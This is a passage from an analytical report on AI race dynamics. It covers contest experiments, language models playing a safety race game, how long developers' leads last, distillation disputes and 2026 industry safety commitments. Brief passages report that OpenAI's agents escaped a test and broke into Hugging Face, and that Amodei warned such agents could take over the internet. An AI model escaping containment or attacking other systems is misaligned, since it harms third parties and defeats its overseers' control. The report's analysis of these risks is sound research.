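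Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Their participants played ten races each and chose between no research, low research and high research, which cost more than three times as much as low. If both players did some research, each also learned a little from the other. Players put in the most effort when they were tied, less when they led and the least when they were behind. Players who started behind won less often.

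Luck is one likely reason for the difference. In Zizzo's game, progress was uncertain, so a follower could hope for a breakthrough. In Kassab and Xie's game, effort always produced the same progress, and the theory predicts that a follower two steps behind will give up. AI research is closer to Zizzo's game because its progress is also uncertain.

A follower in these patent races can also save money by slowing down. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players earn more in every round by choosing the faster option and cannot leave, so the finding about trailing players may not apply to a company that must spend heavily to stay in the race.

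Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they had learned from each other. AI developers that are behind can likewise learn from leaders' published research. If the same effect holds in AI, sharing knowledge would narrow the gap between developers but might also encourage them to keep racing.

Kassab and Xie's review includes two experiments on competition and cooperation. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition between companies' products led companies that were level to invest more and those that were behind to invest less. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, players could do research together or compete. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The greater cooperation between level players fits Roussel and colleagues' prediction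 that evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause more easily than rivals that are slightly apart. The breakdown near the finish suggests that an early agreement to slow down could fail just when the most dangerous systems are close.

### Risk-taking when only the winner is paid

In a contest between two people, a follower who gambles gains little if the leader can make the same bet. If two companies rely on the same new method, it will probably succeed or fail for both, and the leader will stay ahead. The follower may overtake if they bet on different methods. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) modelled a choice between a safe and a risky strategy, and found that the decision to gamble depends on how closely the risky outcomes are linked and on the size of the lead. Subjects in the experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted.

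People may also gamble when it lowers their chance of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran a contest in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In each round, 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway started with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery. A bet had a one in five chance of winning and, in most versions, paid back four times the stake. Whoever had the most units after the draw won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

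In a group of four, the student who bets least wins if the other three all lose their lottery bets, which happens 51% of the time. A student who relies on winning the lottery has at most a 20% chance of beating the others. Betting nothing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, but many students bet heavily.

| Contest | Average bet | Share of bets equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
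| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players who learn the winner's total after each round | 50.5 | 20% |

Eriksen and Kvaløy conclude that competition itself leads people to take excessive risks. But groups of two and four may have behaved differently because a mistake reduces a student's chance of winning by less in the larger group. If nobody else bets, a bet cuts that chance from 50% to 20% in a group of two, but only from 25% to 20% in a group of four. Students in pairs thus had a stronger reason to learn that betting nothing was the best strategy, and more of them did. Among pairs, the share betting nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last, while in groups of four it rose from 20% to 28%.

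Students who were told about the winner bet more, though they might have been expected to learn faster. Different costs cannot explain this, since the incentives were the same with and without the news. The higher the last winner's total, the more the others bet in the next round. Many of them seem to have copied winners who had gambled and been lucky. AI companies could make the same mistake if they hear more about rivals' successful gambles than about the failed ones.

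An earlier experiment, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012), found that people in a contest took more risk when they received results more often. People who invest only for themselves usually take less risk when they do. AI developers compare their models with rivals' every few weeks, so if this result carries over to them, it would also suggest that they take more risk.

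Every version of the Stavanger contest paid only the winner, so the contest doesn't show whether a second prize would have made the students more careful. The students also risked only their chance of a small prize. The contest is better evidence that people can misjudge what a race rewards than that executives would risk a catastrophe.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines contests between professional teams in which one side was ahead after the first stage. The study found no support for the standard theory that the trailing side takes more risks in the second stage because it has "nothing to lose". Professionals who often face this situation may respond differently from students or online volunteers.

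### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and the human participants played Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small and cheap, played the two-player version.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, which was close to the human average of 56%. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

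The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of choosing Unsafe fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every level of risk.

A language model with a human-like average did not necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict each group's choices. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rival's last move accounted for 7% and the gap for 33%. This analysis gives more support to the finding that people respond to their rivals than to the finding that they respond to falling behind. But even for people, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing, with 54% accuracy when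 Safe and Unsafe choices count equally.

To check whether a language model can follow the game at all, Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payment for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
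| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen2.5-7B got the rules right but could not reliably apply them as the race went on. Its play also depended on irrelevant details. Pham and colleagues presented the same game through several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's play when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Showing the model the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%.

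Larger models would probably do better on this test, but Pham and colleagues did not give the test to the seven models in the main comparison. Those models' choices could reflect a sound calculation, a misunderstanding or a reaction to the wording.

### Language models in larger groups

The experiments with three to five players covered only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Each figure in the table shows how often the model chose Unsafe, averaged over the three levels of risk.

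| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily more or less safe as the group grew. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects. The payments also changed with the number of players. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 unit per round in a two-player race and a third of a unit with three players, but lost a fifth of a unit with five. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the lower payments instead of the extra rivals. These results neither support nor contradict the theoretical models in which extra contenders add danger.

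In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when Pham and colleagues told it to act as an executive who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). They suspect this is because unsafe players tend to become leaders, which also complicates the human results. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in every position.

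Such instructions had a much larger effect than position. In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the described executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference.

Language models are poor substitutes for people in this game, and Pham and colleagues do not present them as replacements. Each model tends to repeat a few patterns of play, while the human participants showed a much wider range. Neither group is much like a company, whose decisions involve investors, safety staff, regulators and executives who may disagree about the danger. Reckless play by a language model shows how that model responds to one description of a race, and a different description might produce cautious play.

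### Role-play with decision-makers

Role-play exercises include more of the politics that simple games leave out. In *Intelligence Rising*, a training workshop from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, present and future decision-makers act out possible futures of AI over the coming decades. Some play elected officials of major states and their AI advisers, and others play the chief executives of leading technology companies and their teams, so the exercise covers competition between countries and between companies at the same time.

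*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. The facilitators thought that races between players made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players also found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies with those of their governments.

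These observations help spot problems that a formal model might miss, such as a government that wants to slow down while its leading company does not, but they are weak evidence about how likely a dangerous race is. CSER describes the workshop as a way for decision-makers to experience the tensions of a highly competitive environment, so the designers built the competition into the game. The participants also knew that losing control of an imaginary AI would harm nobody. To find out whether a better second place would make players more cautious, facilitators would have to run the same scenario many times and change only what the loser receives.

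## Whether being first has paid so far

In the experiments above, the researchers set the prize for coming first. Capability and market data show what real developers have gained from it, and as of December 2026 no developer has taken everything. The top model has usually lost the lead within weeks, the closest followers have been months behind, and many customers have chosen models that were not the best.

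### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over several years. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, no later model had led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

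Companies keep the lead longer than models do, because a company's new model often takes the lead from its old one. The record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia's online dashboard, which is based on Epoch's data.

The lead was still changing quickly in autumn 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index, a separate ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Five days later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, though only selected users had access to it. By late November Anthropic was ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

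Leads have also been narrow. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. The table uses March 2026 scores from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), except for ByteDance's, which comes from The Next Web's coverage of the report (2026). The last column applies the standard Elo formula.

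| Company | Arena score | How often people would prefer Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| ByteDance | 1,464 | 56% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

The Next Web puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023. These figures are not comparable, because the 2.7% is ByteDance's 39-point Elo deficit as a share of its score, and the Elo scale has no natural zero. The leading model's 56% win rate is easier to interpret, although votes on ordinary requests may understate the difference on very hard tasks.

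### How far behind the followers are

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public.

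| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no clear trend. They also show each follower's lag at its smallest, because the lag then grows by a day every day until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

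A gap measured in points can change even faster. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* by the Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026). By 4 December the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so measuring the gap in only one of those months would have been misleading.

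Other estimates range from two months to ten. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society, 2026), Graylin says the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Epoch AI finds the best open models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

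A lag of a few months can also represent a large difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month figure is probably lower because the frontier advances in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score often passes it by a wide margin, so the lag is counted from a later date than it would be if progress were steady.

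According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A four-month lag therefore covers about as much progress as a seven- or eight-month lag used to.

All these estimates compare released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. The true gap could therefore be larger than any public index shows.

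### What customers choose and pay

So far, many of the customers attracted by a lead have moved on. If they stayed, even a seven-week lead could be very valuable. In Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Graylin. On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. But customers of these services can switch models unusually easily. A company that has built its software around one model, or a person who has used one chatbot for years, may be slower to leave.

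Trailing developers have attracted customers partly by charging less. Graylin says that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Polyakova, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash performed close to Anthropic's best coding model but cost roughly 28 cents for output that cost $25 elsewhere. This discount helped start a price war in July. She attributes the low prices to government subsidies.

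A follower that comes close enough to the leader can charge more. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October at $10 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). Willison notes that this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only three points higher on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic could still charge a premium for the best model, but it had competition.

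Usage shares can make second place look more profitable than it is. If six models get equal usage and four of them charge a tenth as much as the other two, those four have 67% of the usage but only 17% of the revenue.

Some trailing developers also earn money in ways that don't depend on having the best model. According to Graylin, the Chinese company MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Zhipu (Z.ai) gets over 60% from installing models on business customers' own computers. These figures show that trailing developers can find paying customers, but not that they make a profit.

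A weaker model is sometimes more useful than the best one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Polyakova, the clean-up needed a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 was the one that worked. AI developers' customers can also use open models to compete with them. Cursor announced its own coding model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

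In Gan's model, companies have less reason to race when customers switch easily and the losers keep some sales. So far, the market looks more like that than winner-take-all, at least for customers who can switch easily.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn partly from what leaders publish, as OpenAI did when it used Google's transformer. Leaders also learn from followers. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and that Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Companies also hire one another's researchers, who know which ideas worked and which failed.

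A leader can help its rivals even if it keeps its methods secret, because a successful product proves that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation before answering would give models new abilities, but did not know whether this would work at scale. OpenAI did not reveal its methods, but competitors learned from o1 where to put their effort. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. In March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on Epoch AI's index.

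Arbel and Tokson also argue that o1 changed what the race depended on. Before o1, much of the American lead came from chips, data and money. Once o1 showed that a better method could produce large gains, Chinese labs could compete by inventing their own methods.

Followers can catch up using far less computing power than the leaders did. Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison of three models with similar scores.

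| Model | Release | Score | Estimated training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot reached this level about six months after xAI and OpenAI, using roughly 1% as much computation as xAI and 9% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, but even if they were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used much less computation. A lead is worth less when others can match it within six months using far less computation.

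### How much followers owe to distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy abilities without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

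The numbers in a second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

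These total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work.

The number of exchanges does not show how much a follower's model improved. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategies and said it made development much faster and cheaper. They also said DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. If that is right, DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months partly by copying American models and partly by learning that the approach worked.

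Chinese commentators dispute this account. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*). Graylin argues that most laboratories distil one another's models, and that China's progress is hard to attribute to copying because its researchers publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

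She Zongming offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moonshot could still have used its 23 million exchanges from May to July to train a model released in October. But Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to original changes in its design, and a model can benefit from both copying and invention.

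Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, and it requires access to the leader's model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's public Fable model, but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models with weaker safeguards. A leader can therefore slow its followers by restricting access to its best model, but then it loses the revenue from selling that model.

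### The argument that there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson conclude that first place in AI is worth having, but is the same kind of advantage as a lead in any other competitive industry. AI development has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A country could win a lasting victory only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and few people mean that by winning a race. They also argue that customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable, and care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence.

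Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept technological leads for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper. They think AI is different because its advances spread through publications, public access to models and hiring.

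In an interview with Sweet, the economist Jason Furman also sees no finish line. He contrasts AI with social networks, where people had to join Facebook because their friends were there. One person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude, and switching is fairly easy. He also asks whether AI models are like ever-faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can reach 500 miles an hour, but most people don't, so the best model may matter to fewer and fewer customers.

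Furman observes that the companies' valuations and spending nevertheless look like bets on taking most of the market. This is evidence of what investors believe, and they may be wrong. He considers it an open question whether AI will follow the winner-take-most pattern of earlier internet companies.

He does think first place matters for national security, including cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best system "just may not work". He thinks it also matters for the stock market, because the location of the leading companies affects who becomes rich from owning them.

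Cybersecurity shows how a short lead can have lasting effects. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix theirs. According to Epoch AI's brief, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Graylin argues that Anthropic's advantage was very brief, since OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was soon just as good at this work. But vulnerabilities fixed during a short lead stay fixed after it ends, and an attacker with a short lead could likewise keep whatever it stole.

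### Whether small leads could become lasting ones

The strongest reply to Arbel, Tokson and Furman is that past leads were short because nothing made them grow. Revenue could make future leads grow, because a leader with more of it can buy more computing power and build a better model, which brings in more revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback, which would give the company with the most users an advantage that others could not download.

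Fortune (2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to a combined total of about $740 billion in 2026. If the frontier comes to depend mainly on data centre spending on this scale, AI will look more like advanced chipmaking, where leads have lasted for decades. Kimi K2.5 is evidence against this, since Moonshot matched older models with a small fraction of the computing power. That evidence is limited, though, because it is easier to match older models with little computing power than to match the newest ones.

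Recursive self-improvement is the more powerful mechanism, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would make a lead last. Each further gain in AI has tended to require several times as much computing power, and hardware and electricity would limit how fast a system could improve itself. Unless self-improvement produces exponential growth, they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

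A simple calculation suggests that the growth rate is only part of the answer. If a follower goes through exactly the same process as the leader, but four months later, it stays four months behind however fast both improve. But the faster they improve, the more difference those four months make. If the amount of research that each company's AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI does 26% more than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI does 16 times as much.

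A 16-fold lead could be decisive if the leader used it to capture the market or block the follower within four months. If the leader did neither, the follower would reach the same point four months later. The lag would grow only if the follower improved more slowly, for instance because it had fewer chips or could no longer learn from the leader.

AI appears to have begun doing a substantial share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

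If this were already making leads last, Anthropic should have pulled away from its rivals during 2026, but by October it had not, at least with its public models. Claude Opus 5.5 was three points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index and five ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, and Google took the lead within days. Anthropic's measures may also overstate the effect on progress, because the 26% is based on ratings by its own models and a 45-fold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in discoveries.

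Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up from AI (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

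A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026). The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements, while an executive in an interview has reason to make the company's progress sound good. But he may have been describing newer models, and AI could help a company release models more often before it changes the long-run trend.

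Self-improvement at every leading company would also speed up the whole race without necessarily widening the gaps between companies. If the leader sells a model that speeds up AI research, some of the speed-up can go to its rivals. Anthropic found that Alibaba had copied Claude's outputs and had also used Claude to help design new models and build the systems for training them.

That could change once AI does most AI research. A leader might then earn more by using its best model for its own research than by selling it. If it kept the model to itself, followers would have no outputs to copy and might not learn that a new method had worked. Leads were short from 2024 to 2026, but people led most of the research in those years and companies sold models close to their best, so the period is a poor guide to what would happen once AI does most of the research.

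A run of short leads doesn't rule out a lasting one, because a winner-take-all race needs only one lead that never ends. If each new leader since February 2024 had had a 5% chance of staying ahead permanently, there would still have been a 42% chance that 17 in a row would lose the lead. An early warning of a lasting lead would be rivals falling more months behind with each release. Outsiders could see this only if the leader kept releasing its best models or let independent testers evaluate them.

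## How developers have acted when rivals were close

Since 2024, every leading developer has nearly always had a rival within a few months of it. In 2026 the heads of several developers called for a slowdown, so their promises can be compared with what they did next.

### Safety rules that mention rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. People often call this promise "stop and assist". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. A company that thought second place was worthless would not make this promise. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so it can keep competing without breaking its word. In late 2026 Anthropic's best public model ranked above OpenAI's, and the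 two companies were still competing.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's, though they could fall most of the way to that level. If every developer had this rule, the least careful one would largely determine how strong the others' safeguards were.

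Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed this commitment. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new text, which says the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Once a rival is close, Anthropic may still hold back a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the clause no longer requires it to.

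This resembles how the leader behaves in the Armstrong model, where it is only as careful as its lead allows. Public models have usually had short, narrow leads, which suggests the clause would rarely require a delay. Anthropic's internal models may be further ahead, though, and whether the clause requires a delay depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead.

The clause mentions the lead, so it is direct evidence that rivals affect Anthropic's policy. It is weaker evidence that the company became less careful, because Anthropic might have abandoned the older promise anyway once keeping it became burdensome. In that case, the new text only states more openly what the company would have done.

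Anthropic had just loosened one rule because of its rivals, but it was still willing to lose business over another. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply its own models for classified networks. OpenAI says it has many of the same safety concerns, but Axios reports that critics think the deal leaves broad room for military use. The refusal also helped Anthropic's reputation, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

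### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

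Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

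*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the nine hours that followed. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Late that night David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that not doing so would show that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour the companies it regulates.

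Sacks was right that an endorsement requires no sacrifice. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first if it expects its rivals to keep racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Refusing to slow down unilaterally is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Whether a company helps make a joint slowdown possible, for instance by letting outsiders check its progress, is better evidence of its sincerity.

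Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors may break it by agreeing to limit their output. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman told his followers that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, and that it didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could both be right, since antitrust law can explain why the companies did not announce a joint speed limit but does not stop any company from slowing down alone.

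### How much delay a lead allows

Amodei also wrote that any slowdown by democracies will be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Anthropic's scaling policy contains a similar condition based on the company's own lead.

For example, if American companies were four months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last eight months. In that time the Americans would make four months' worth of progress, so they would gain only four months of extra time. A gentler slowdown could last longer, but the total delay would still be four months.

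In Gan's model, if all three companies cut capability research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, they would finish about four months later, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used it well. Most estimates put the American lead at well below a year.

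The lead might last longer than the simple calculation implies, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and could slow down if American developers did. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which could widen the lead, and to seek an agreement with China, which would make the size of the lead matter less. The condition assumes that a rival country would take any chance to pull ahead, and that this would be dangerous. Someone who doubts either assumption would accept a longer delay.

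### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

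- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the other layers and receive their reports.

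The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

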